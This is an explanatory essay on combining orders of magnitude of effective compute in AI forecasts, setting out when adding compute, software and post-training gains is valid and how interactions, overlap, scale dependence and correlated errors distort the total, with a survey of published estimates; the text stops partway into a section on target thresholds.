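# Adding orders of magnitude of effective compute: when the sum is justified and how dependence between drivers distorts it

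## What effective compute is and why forecasters add orders of magnitude

Effective compute is a measure of progress in artificial intelligence that counts every improvement as if it were extra computation spent on training. Developers improve models by training with more computation, finding better algorithms and data, and refining models after the main training run. Effective compute puts these gains on one scale by expressing each as the amount of extra computation an older method would have needed to reach the same result. Forecasters write each gain as a power of ten, add the exponents, and treat the sum as the total progress over the period. The sum is correct only if the gains multiply together.

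### Training compute and its logarithm

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For language models, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts about 6 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^11 = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

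The same work explains why people plot performance against the logarithm of compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and tracked the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss fell in proportion to C^(-0.05), where C is training compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(-0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes ten times as much compute again. Going from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP brings the same proportional improvement as going from 10^24 to 10^25, although the second step takes a thousand times as much extra computation. The curve seems to flatten after an initial drop when plotted on ordinary axes, but it is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

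Loss is not quite what most people mean by capability, but broader measures show a similar pattern. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. Within families of models that share a training recipe, the score rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the average slope implies that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39. Closing the gap with compute alone, on an unchanged recipe, would take about 2.7 orders of magnitude. The slope is uncertain, and the three model families they used give estimates from 2.3 to 3.8 orders of magnitude. Scores on a single benchmark level off because they cannot exceed 100%. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits them with an S-shaped function of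 the logarithm of compute.

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, and a gain of x times is log10(x) OOMs. So 3x is about 0.5 OOMs, 5x is about 0.7, 100x is 2 and 100,000x is 5. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, gains that multiply can be added in OOMs. If one change brings a gain of 3x and another multiplies the result by 30, the total gain is 90x, or 0.477 + 1.477 = 1.954 OOMs. But this arithmetic gives no reason to think that two particular gains do multiply. If they don't, the sum will be wrong even if the forecaster estimated each gain carefully.

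### Putting software on the same scale

Unlike compute, algorithmic progress has no unit of its own, so researchers usually measure it by how much it reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines this measure for any pair of algorithms. If the older algorithm needs compute C to reach some level of performance and the newer one needs only C/f, then f is the newer algorithm's compute-equivalent gain. For example, if the older algorithm needs 10^24 FLOP and the newer one needs 2 × 10^23, the gain is 5, or 0.7 OOM.

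The definition also covers improvements that developers make after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) add an enhancement, such as the use of a web browser, to a model with training compute C. They then estimate the compute C' that the plain model would have needed to reach the same benchmark score. The gain is C'/C. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had gains above 5 on the relevant benchmarks. They caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the training compute, since extra compute tends to help on nearly everything.

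Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute in its *Gradient Updates* newsletter as the gain times the compute the developer actually used. A run of 10^24 FLOP with a gain of 5 has an effective compute of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Taking base-10 logarithms turns this product into a sum, 24 + 0.7 = 24.7. Epoch AI plots capability as a line that rises with the logarithm of compute. Better software shifts the line to the left, by the same distance everywhere if the old and new lines are parallel.

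The older method in the comparison is the reference algorithm, and the size of the gain depends on it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an example from machine translation. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, matched an earlier system called Seq2Seq with 61 times less compute and a stronger earlier system, GNMT, with 9 times less. Its gain is therefore 1.8 OOMs against Seq2Seq but just under 1 against GNMT. Effective compute is measured in the FLOP that the reference algorithm would have needed, so a figure for it has no definite meaning unless the reference is specified.

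### From AlexNet to "Counting the OOMs"

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, mainly studied networks that sort photographs into categories. Their baseline was AlexNet, which set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They took open-source versions of later networks, trained each until it matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and counted the FLOP used. By 2019 the most efficient, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. That is a gain of 1.6 OOMs in seven years, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months.

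Hernandez and Brown's paper contains two different kinds of multiplication. The first breaks down the compute needed to reach AlexNet's level. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass, so it needed 44 times less compute (22 × 2). This multiplication is always valid because total compute is by definition the number of passes times the FLOP in each. The second multiplication combines two separate trends. Between 2012 and 2018, training compute in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold, and efficiency at AlexNet's level improved 25-fold. Multiplying the two gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, or 6.9 orders of magnitude (5.5 + 1.4).

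They meant this as the saving relative to a developer who scaled up the models of 2012, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, until they matched the systems of 2018. Nobody had done that, and the 25x came from a task far smaller than the runs they applied it to. They called the estimate more speculative than the rest of the paper, described the trends as "somehow multiplicative", and warned elsewhere that efficiency gains may combine in non-linear ways that are hard to predict. They also thought 25x was probably too low, because it leaves out the advances that first made a new capability possible.

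Epoch AI later raised a different objection, that the measured pace of algorithmic progress depends on the chosen level of accuracy. Old models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. But they might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard target, which makes algorithms seem responsible for nearly all the progress. The choice of target can change the estimated pace by about a factor of ten. In the study that raised this objection, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to a hundred vision systems, and found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

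*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to text and found that the required compute halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Its model has an "effective" number of parameters and an "effective" amount of training data, each of which grows by a constant percentage a year even when the actual amounts stay fixed. Compute is roughly 6 times parameters times data, so the growth rates of the two effective quantities add up to the growth rate of effective compute due to algorithms. The model therefore assumes that the two gains multiply, and fitting it to data estimates their growth rates.

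Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this into a forecast that many people outside the field read. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, has the subtitle "Counting the OOMs". He sorted progress into three categories. The first is compute, meaning bigger training runs. The second is algorithmic efficiencies, by which he meant improvements that yield a better base model for the same compute. The third he named "unhobbling": removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. He put the trend in compute at about 0.5 OOM a year and the trend in algorithmic efficiencies at about the same. His figures for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and for the four years after GPT-4, were these:

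| Category | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiencies | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | outside the total | outside the total |

He extrapolated from the left-hand column to the right-hand one. About five OOMs separated GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-schooler. If about five more followed, he expected another jump of the same size, and he thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. To illustrate a 100,000x increase, he supposed that GPT-4 had taken three months to train and calculated that a leading laboratory in 2027 could train an equivalent model in a minute.

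Two trends of 0.5 OOM a year add up to 4 OOMs over four years, so the best guess of 5 needs compute to grow faster than its trend, towards the +3 that Aschenbrenner called plausible. The 0.5 for algorithms is also rounded up, since a doubling every nine months is 0.40 OOM a year and a doubling every eight months is 0.45. Over four years the rounding adds between 0.2 and 0.4 OOM, which looks small but is a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2.5. These discrepancies don't invalidate the forecast, whose stated range is a thousandfold wide.

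Readers often remember unhobbling as a third number in the sum, but Aschenbrenner left it out of his 3 to 6 OOMs. He used the term for reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), prompting a model to reason step by step, tools, longer inputs, and "scaffolding", meaning programs that organise several calls to a model into one piece of work. He wrote that these were hard to place on one scale with compute and algorithms, though he gave rough equivalents for some. He put step-by-step reasoning at more than 10x on mathematics and reasoning problems, and cited a survey by Epoch AI that put techniques of this kind at 5x to 30x on many benchmarks. In the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs more computation at the time of use had replaced 1 OOM of training compute. He suggested that 4 OOMs more might be worth about 3 OOMs of pretraining if language models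 behaved in the same way. He judged the combined gains from unhobbling to be of roughly similar magnitude to those from compute and algorithms. Adding post-training as a third term is a step he described but did not take, and it is open to dispute.

Researchers still use the unit. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts overall AI progress at about 15x (1.2 OOMs) of effective compute a year, and tries to work out what each further OOM would add once AI systems match the best human experts. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, lists several faults in the concept but keeps it as a useful abstraction, noting that major AI laboratories use it in their strategic planning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to reach a given capability, which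 is how Hernandez and Brown measured it. It gives the example of a 700-fold fall since 2019 in the time it takes to train a model to GPT-2's loss.

### A running example

The sections that follow test one forecast. It is an invented illustration, with round numbers that nobody has estimated from data. A forecaster looks four years ahead and expects gains from each of three drivers, the causes of progress that she counts separately:

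| Driver | Term in the sum | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.0 OOMs | 100x |
| Software | +2.0 OOMs | 100x |
| Post-training | +1.0 OOM | 10x |
| Total | +5.0 OOMs | 100,000x |

Suppose the largest training run today uses 10^26 FLOP (also invented) and the largest run in four years uses 10^28. The other three OOMs in the forecast are savings relative to today's methods. The forecast therefore implies that a developer who kept today's software and post-training would need 10^31 FLOP to match the new model, although nobody will perform that experiment. The total happens to equal Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs, but his figure covers only compute and algorithms.

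A small change in the total makes a large difference to the claim. Subtracting half an OOM reduces 100,000x to about 32,000x, and subtracting a whole one reduces it to 10,000x. Checking the three entries separately doesn't help much, because each could be a fair estimate of its own driver while their combined gain still differed from 5.0. We also need to know what must be true of the gains, and of how the forecaster measured them, for 5.0 to be the right total.

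## What kind of independence the sum requires

Forecasters often defend the sum by saying that the drivers are independent. "Independent" can mean at least four things, and the sum requires only some of them. The first question is what must be true of compute, software and post-training for 2 + 2 + 1 to equal 5 in the running example.

### Separability

Let C be a model's training compute. Let A be the software multiplier, which is 1 for the reference algorithm and 100 for software with a compute-equivalent gain of 100x. Let H be the post-training multiplier, on the same kind of scale. Suppose that performance depends on these three numbers only through their product:

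performance = F(C × A × H)

Here F can be any function that always rises when its input rises. The reference algorithm has A = 1 and H = 1, so effective compute, E, has to satisfy

F(E × 1 × 1) = F(C × A × H)

Because F always rises, two inputs can give the same performance only if they are equal. So E = C × A × H, and taking logarithms gives the forecaster's sum:

log E = log C + log A + log H

This condition is separability. In the running example, log E is 28 + 2 + 1 = 31.

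F drops out of the derivation, so it can be a straight line or an S-shaped curve, as long as it keeps rising. Once a benchmark reaches its ceiling, many different values of E give the same score, so effective compute has no definite value.

The multipliers have to share a target and a reference algorithm. Hernandez and Brown report that batch normalisation, a technique that steadies training, cut the compute needed to reach the accuracy of a network called Inception by 14x. They also credit sparsity, which means leaving out many of a network's connections, with cutting the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy by at least 4.3x. Multiplying the two gives 60x, more than the 44x they measured for all the improvements between 2012 and 2019. Some of the gap may be a real interaction, but the product has no clear meaning because the 14x was measured for a different target.

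Separability also implies that a tenfold improvement in software raises capability exactly as much as a tenfold increase in compute. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this when they estimate whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. They needed to know how strongly capability responds to better software, which is hard to observe directly, so they assumed separability and used the response to compute instead. They took that response from the slope of Epoch AI's capabilities index against the logarithm of compute. Their figure for software has no support if separability fails.

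On a graph of performance against log compute, separability means that an improvement moves the curve left by the same distance at every level of compute, and by the same distance whichever other improvements the developer has already made. Ho and colleagues write the straight-line version as

capability = k × log C + b

Better software raises b without changing the slope k, so a rise of Δb moves the line left by Δb/k. The paper acknowledges that k might change too, but assumes it is constant because there was too little data to test this.

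*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* contrasts two ways of comparing the algorithms of 2020 with those of 2024. A researcher can measure how much more compute the 2020 algorithms would need to match the 2024 ones, or how much less the 2024 algorithms would need to match the 2020 ones. Both methods give the same ratio if the curves are parallel, but generally not if their slopes differ. There is little experimental evidence on how far the two answers differ in practice.

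If the curve had moved by the same distance everywhere, the measured pace of progress would be the same for every target accuracy. Image classifiers offer a rough check of this. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the required compute halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80%, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.7 months for 88%. Parallel curves therefore look like a tolerable approximation over most of that range, but not at the top.

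### Two improvements, separately and together

The sum requires each gain to stay the same whichever other improvements are present. This requirement is easy to overlook because testing improvements one at a time can't show when it fails. Suppose the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some score. With software improvement A alone it needs 50, a gain of 2x, and with software improvement B alone it needs 33, a gain of 3x.

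| Compute needed | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 100 | 33 |
| With A | 50 | 17 if the gains multiply; 25 if the combined gain is 4x |

If the gains multiply, the combined gain is 6x and the new method needs 17 units. In OOMs, 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78. If it needs 25 units instead, the combined gain is only 4x, or 0.60 OOM. The interaction is then 0.60 − 0.78 = −0.18 OOM, and the gains are sub-multiplicative. The baseline requirement of 100 units and the requirements of 50 and 33 units with each improvement alone are the same in both cases, so only an experiment with both improvements can distinguish them. Gundlach and colleagues describe the multiplicative case as the conventional assumption, but in their own tests on small language models, the combined gains were well below the product of the individual gains.

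Look at what happens in the 4x case when a developer adds the improvements one at a time. If A comes first, compute falls from 100 to 50 and then B takes it to 25, so each improvement is worth 2x. If B comes first, it is worth 3x, and A then takes compute from 33 to 25, which is only 1.33x. Neither order gives the "true" gain of A or B, because no such number exists. But both orders give the right total:

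- A first: 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 OOM
- B first: 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60 OOM

A sum of OOMs is exact whenever the forecaster measures each gain on top of the ones before it. If the gains are separable, she can instead measure each one alone against the old method, and the sum is still exact. Most forecasts use separately measured gains, usually because nobody has run the combined experiment.

Parallel curves don't rule out an interaction. At every level of compute, the curve for A could lie 0.30 OOM to the left of the old one, the curve for B 0.48 OOM and the curve for both 0.60 OOM. All four curves would be parallel, but the separate gains would add up to 0.78 OOM, which is 0.18 OOM more than the combined gain.

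The running example has three drivers, and so three pairs that might interact. An interaction of −0.18 in one pair would reduce the total from 100,000x to about 67,000x. The same interaction in all three pairs would reduce it to about 30,000x. The three drivers together could also have a joint effect beyond these pairwise interactions.

### Four meanings of "independent"

When someone calls the drivers independent, they may mean that the gains multiply, that a gain keeps its size as compute grows, that changing one driver does not change the others, or that errors in the estimates are unrelated. Any of these can be false while the rest are true, and each failure causes a different problem.

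The central estimate is wrong if the gains don't multiply, as in the interaction above. It is also wrong if the terms overlap, meaning the forecaster counts the same gain in two of them. Suppose her software estimate comes from benchmark scores of finished models, and 0.3 OOM of it is due to post-training. If she then adds 1.0 OOM for post-training, her total will be 5.0 when it should be 4.7. The underlying gains may still multiply, so an experiment on combined gains wouldn't reveal the double counting.

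A gain can also change with the scale of training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* contrasts an algorithm that gives a 2x gain at both 10^15 and 10^25 FLOP with a hypothetical one whose gain grows from 2x at 10^15 to 1,000x at 10^25. One experiment at any scale is enough to measure the constant gain, but measuring the growing one takes experiments at many scales.

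Scale dependence makes the sum wrong when compute growth departs from its past trend. Suppose that, of the 2.0 OOMs in the software term, 1.5 would occur at any scale and 0.5 occurs only because compute grows by 2 OOMs. If compute does grow by 2, the total of 5.0 is right. If it grows by only 1, the forecaster will subtract 1 and expect 4.0, but she should expect 3.75, because the software term also shrinks by 0.25. If compute doesn't grow at all, she will expect 3.0, but the right figure is 2.5.

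This is probably why a model can ignore scale dependence for a long time without trouble. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats algorithmic and data progress as a constant multiplier on pretraining compute. It argues that gains that grow with compute wouldn't change its results, since rescaling another coefficient would have the same effect. That substitution should be harmless while compute grows steadily, but forecasters can't rely on it to predict what happens when growth slows.

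Scale dependence can also make the sum too low. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which a capability index equals min(A, T) × T, where A is software and T is training compute. If both start at 10, the index is 100. Raising only software to 100 leaves the index unchanged, because compute is still 10. Raising only compute to 100 brings the index to 1,000, a gain of 1 OOM. Raising both brings it to 10,000, a gain of 2 OOMs. Adding the separate gains therefore gives 1 OOM, when the combined gain is 2.

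A causal link between drivers is compatible with separability. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers have to run experiments to develop and check new algorithms, and that some of this work involves training large models. More compute may therefore lead to better software, and AI systems that help with research may speed up software progress further. Such links can change the values of C, A and H, but the product of the three is still the effective compute.

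A causal link between drivers does make a "what if" forecast wrong if the forecaster changes only one driver. Suppose a government asks her what would happen if export controls cut growth in compute from 2 OOMs to 1. She subtracts 1 from her total of 5.0 and answers 4.0. But if researchers with less compute also find fewer improvements, and this lowers software progress by 0.5 OOM, the correct answer is 3.5.

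A causal link resembles scale dependence, and both lower the answer in this scenario. Under scale dependence, developers have the same algorithms but get less out of them, while under a causal link they never find some of those algorithms. Correcting for one effect therefore does not correct for the other. Past data may not separate the two cleanly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were scaling up, and that with compute fixed they might have found ways to get more out of small runs instead.

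### Correlated errors and the mean of a sum

The remaining meaning of independence concerns the forecaster's mistakes. If she is too optimistic about AI investment, she may overestimate both compute and software, but this doesn't necessarily bias her total upwards.

Let X and Y be two terms in OOMs, and let p(x, y) be the probability that they turn out to be x and y. Then

mean(X + Y) = Σ (x + y) p(x, y) = Σ x p(x) + Σ y p(y) = mean(X) + mean(Y)

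The joint distribution p(x, y) contains all the information about correlation. Summing it over y leaves only p(x), the forecast for X alone, and summing it over x likewise leaves only p(y). The mean of X + Y therefore equals the mean of X plus the mean of Y, whatever the correlation. The argument extends to any number of terms.

Suppose compute and software will each add either 1 or 3 OOMs with equal probability, so each has a mean of 2.

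| How the errors are related | Possible totals | Mean total | Mean multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 2, 4 or 6 OOMs (25%, 50%, 25%) | 4 OOMs | about 255,000x |
| Always in the same direction | 2 or 6 OOMs (50% each) | 4 OOMs | about 500,000x |
| Always in opposite directions | 4 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 10,000x |

The mean total is 4 in every row, but correlated errors greatly affect the range around it, and the variance formula shows by how much. In the running example, correlation alone is no reason to move the total from 5.0, provided that 2.0, 2.0 and 1.0 are the means of the three forecasts.

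The result holds only in OOMs, as the right-hand column shows. Once we convert OOMs to ordinary multiples, the average depends heavily on the correlation, because a small chance of 6 OOMs outweighs all the other outcomes.

The medians of two terms don't always add up to the median of their total, which matters because many forecasters probably have a median in mind when they give a best guess. Suppose each term has a 60% chance of being 1 OOM and a 40% chance of being 3. Each median is 1, so the medians sum to 2. If the errors are unrelated, the total is 2 in only 36% of cases and its median is 4. If the errors always go the same way, the median is 2. The mean total is 3.6 in both cases. When forecasts are roughly symmetric in OOMs, the mean and median nearly coincide and the problem mostly goes away.

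The result also assumes that the total is the sum of the terms. If the gains interact, and the interaction is larger when both terms are large, correlation can shift the centre too.

### Correlation in the historical data

Compute and software have also risen together in the past, and this correlation is easy to confuse with a correlation between forecast errors. The historical correlation matters earlier, when researchers estimate the terms of the sum. If every new generation of models has both more compute and better algorithms, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from each. For this reason, Ho and colleagues measured the effect of compute only within families of models that share a recipe.

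More data would help with that problem, but not with another that Whitfill (2025) raised about the 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models* in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The study's statistical model assumes that all developers in the same year have equally good algorithms. In reality some have better ones, and this affects how much compute and data they choose to use. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the model attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data, and its estimate of software progress is too low. If better algorithms let developers use less data, the estimate is too high. Whitfill thinks either is possible.

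To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations using the dataset sizes and dates of the models in the 2024 study. Whitfill set true progress in data efficiency at 45% a year and varied the correlation between dataset size and unobserved algorithm quality. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard method estimated progress of 16.5% a year, and with −0.5 it estimated 93%. These figures depend on how much algorithm quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume, so they are only illustrative.

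An error of this kind in the software term changes the total by the same amount. Forecasters can get the compute term by counting FLOP, so nothing in that term offsets it. Perfect separability wouldn't remove the error, because the software term is wrong before anyone adds it.

| Failure | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | An improvement's gain changes when another is present | Test the improvements together and add the interaction to the sum |
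| Overlap | Two terms draw on the same improvement | Assign each improvement to one term |
| Scale dependence | Small and large runs show different gains | Estimate the gain at the compute level in the forecast |
| Causal link | A change in one driver alters the path of another | Forecast the drivers jointly for each scenario |
| Correlated forecast errors | One assumption pushes several terms up or down | Keep the mean total and adjust the range |
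| Correlation in historical data | The software estimate depends on which developers chose to use more compute or data | Run experiments that vary compute and algorithms separately |

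## Estimating the compute and software terms

Forecasters can roughly count the compute term, but they have to infer the software term from the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. Published estimates of the software term range from under half an OOM a year to well over one. In the running example, each term is 2.0 OOMs over four years, or 0.5 OOMs a year.

### Compute

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training text, analysts can calculate the compute with the 6-FLOP rule. Otherwise, they can estimate it from the chips used and the training time. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 15 days on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, each with a top speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP a second. At that speed, the chips would have done 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The actual figure was 3.1 × 10^23, so they ran at about 20% of their top speed. An analyst who guessed 40% would have overestimated the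 compute by a factor of two, or 0.3 OOM.

To get a growth rate, researchers plot the logarithm of compute against release date for many models and fit a straight line. The slope is the number of OOMs a year. A doubling time of T months equals 0.301 × 12/T OOMs a year. Ho and colleagues (2024) use an estimate by Jaime Sevilla and others (2022) that training compute had doubled about every six months since the start of deep learning. That is 0.60 OOM a year, or 2.4 over four years.

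The Rosetta Stone paper of December 2025 allows a rough check on more recent models. Ho and colleagues found that the capability score of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, and they attribute about 0.30 of this to software, which leaves 0.25 for compute. Since each OOM of compute adds about 0.39 to the score, compute must have grown by about 0.65 OOM a year, or 4.5x. The 0.55 and the 0.30 come from slightly different sets of models, so I would only say that the growth was somewhere around 0.6 OOM a year.

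A long-run slope can also obscure a recent change. In its 2026 newsletter on software progress, Epoch AI says that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If training compute stays flat for one year of a four-year forecast and then returns to growing 0.6 OOMs a year, the compute term is 1.8 OOMs instead of 2.4.

The newest models are the hardest to place on the trend line because developers of leading closed models often don't disclose their training compute. A trend that runs up to 2026 must either rely on outside guesses or leave those models out. Published databases also contain errors. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, released *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis of software progress. Early versions gave a rate of 200x a year, largely because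 the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong.

Most of these figures also leave out the compute that developers use after pretraining. The MIRI analysis says this was probably below 10% of pretraining compute for the vast majority of the models studied, but names xAI's Grok 4 as a model that used a lot. If post-training compute grows from 10% of pretraining compute to 100%, total training compute rises by a further factor of 2.0/1.1, or 0.26 OOM, which a count of pretraining alone would miss.

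### The largest run or the typical leading model

"Frontier compute" can mean the largest training run at a given date, the compute behind the best-performing model, or the trend among prominent models generally. These can differ widely. Epoch AI's database of notable models includes models that are highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, state of the art or historically important. Its trend line was near 10^23 FLOP in 2024–25, but the data for the Rosetta Stone paper include three models with between about 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three OOMs above that line.

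The gap in level matters because the lines rise at different rates. Gundlach and colleagues use the trend among notable models and point out that the line through the top-performing model at each date is steeper. A forecaster who applies the growth rate of notable models to the top-performing ones will therefore underestimate their growth.

The best model is not always the one with the most compute. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and Ho and colleagues estimate that it performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute, a difference of 0.7 OOM. If the forecaster expects the leading model in four years to use 10^28 FLOP, the compute term is 2.0 when measured from a current largest run of 10^26 FLOP, but 2.7 when measured from a current leading model that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

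The leading model seems the better choice for forecasting capability, because the software term also describes what leading models achieve. The largest run suits forecasts of spending or electricity demand better. Either works if the forecaster uses the same definition at both ends of the period and takes the software estimate from the same kind of model. A developer with weak algorithms may take the lead with an enormous run, and combining its compute with a more efficient developer's software would be a mistake.

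### A time trend inside a scaling law

The 2024 study of language models begins with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and A, B, α and β are constants. The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow.

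Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each token become more useful over time. They replace N with N × e^(nt) and D with D × e^(dt), where t is the number of years since a reference date. The growth rate of effective compute due to software is n + d.

They fitted about 90 versions of this formula to results from 231 models tested on two collections of Wikipedia articles and one of newspaper text. They compared the versions by how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version drops E, which they could not estimate precisely from their data.

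The fit doesn't produce n and d directly. It produces the yearly fall in each part of the loss, and dividing by the exponent turns this into a rate of progress:

- Parameters: n = 0.004/0.068 = 0.06 a year
- Data: d = 0.036/0.040 = 0.90 a year

Together these add up to 0.96 a year in natural logarithms, or 0.42 OOM. At that rate, the required compute halves every 8.7 months, close to the paper's median of 8.4. The headline figure of eight months also includes estimates from other versions of the formula.

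The first version of the paper, from March 2024, gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues hardly changed the central estimate but gave a wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 0.16 to 1.8 OOMs a year.

Ho and colleagues also extrapolated an exponential trend from 2014 to 2023 and got a total software gain of about 22,000x, or 4.3 OOMs. Training compute grew about a millionfold, or 6 OOMs, over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and say that no gain of even 10,000x appears directly in their data. Gundlach and colleagues later looked for the gains in experiments. The 22,000x figure is best treated as a historical estimate, because the data end in 2023. The data also measure how well models predict text, and Ho and colleagues deliberately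 left out post-training.

### Later estimates

In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues use the straight-line model, capability = k log C + b. They took k, the effect of compute, as the average slope across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. With k fixed, they could calculate b for any model whose compute they knew. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing that by k, which was 0.387 per OOM, gives 0.77 OOM a year, or about 6x.

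The estimate of software progress depends almost entirely on the slope k. It ranges from 4x a year using the LLaMA 2 family, which has the steepest slope, to 20x using LLaMA 3.1, which has the shallowest. A shallower slope means compute contributed less to the same improvement, so software must have contributed more. Ho and colleagues say they are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

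Other methods in the same paper give both lower and higher estimates. Estimating k from all the models at once gives software progress of 2.7x to 3.5x, but this slope is probably too steep, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. A regression on both compute and release date gives 20x, though their effects are hard to separate.

MIRI's analysis instead estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls once some model has reached it, which the author calls catch-up progress. The author took 13 score thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and found the models that reached each threshold with less compute than any before them. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly fall in the compute required. The median across thresholds was 1.21 OOMs a year (16x), and a weighted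 mean was 1.76 (57x, rounded to 60x in the title). After considering other evidence, the author settled on 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

Catch-up is likely to be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the outputs of the model they are chasing. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Counting this as a software gain of 1.5 OOMs would ignore the compute used to train BERT. Imitation also requires a stronger model to copy, so a developer can't use it to surpass every existing model. Our forecaster wants to know how capable the leading model will be, so she shouldn't put a catch-up rate in her sum.

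Epoch AI reviewed these and other estimates in 2026 and offered a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The estimate covers all training, including post-training, and is a personal judgement that might change from day to day. One comparison used to support it is between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3. The newer model used about the same training compute but did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests progress of 2x to 5x a year. However, developers may tune models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

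| Estimate | Gain per year | OOMs per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 2.8x (1.5x to 64x) | 0.45 (0.2 to 1.8) | Text prediction, 2012–2023; pretraining only |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x (1x to 50x) | 0.8 (0 to 1.7) | Benchmark scores of the most capable models since 2023; mostly pretraining |
| MIRI, 2025, measured | 16x to 60x | 1.2 to 1.8 | Catch-up to levels already reached, 2023–2025; some post-training |
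| MIRI, 2025, overall view | 20x (2x to 200x) | 1.3 (0.3 to 2.3) | Catch-up, recent years and the year ahead |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10x (2x to 50x) | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) | All training, including post-training |

The studies measure different things, and several of the later ones include some post-training, so the third column doesn't show that software progress has tripled. The running example has 2.0 OOMs for software and 1.0 for post-training, so its combined 3.0 should be compared with Epoch AI's guess of 4.0. At a constant rate, Epoch AI's 80% interval becomes 1.2 to 6.8 OOMs over four years. The forecaster's 3.0 is therefore a reasonable entry, as is almost any value near it.

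### How the threshold changes the answer

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reported that the measured pace of software progress in image classifiers can differ about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one.

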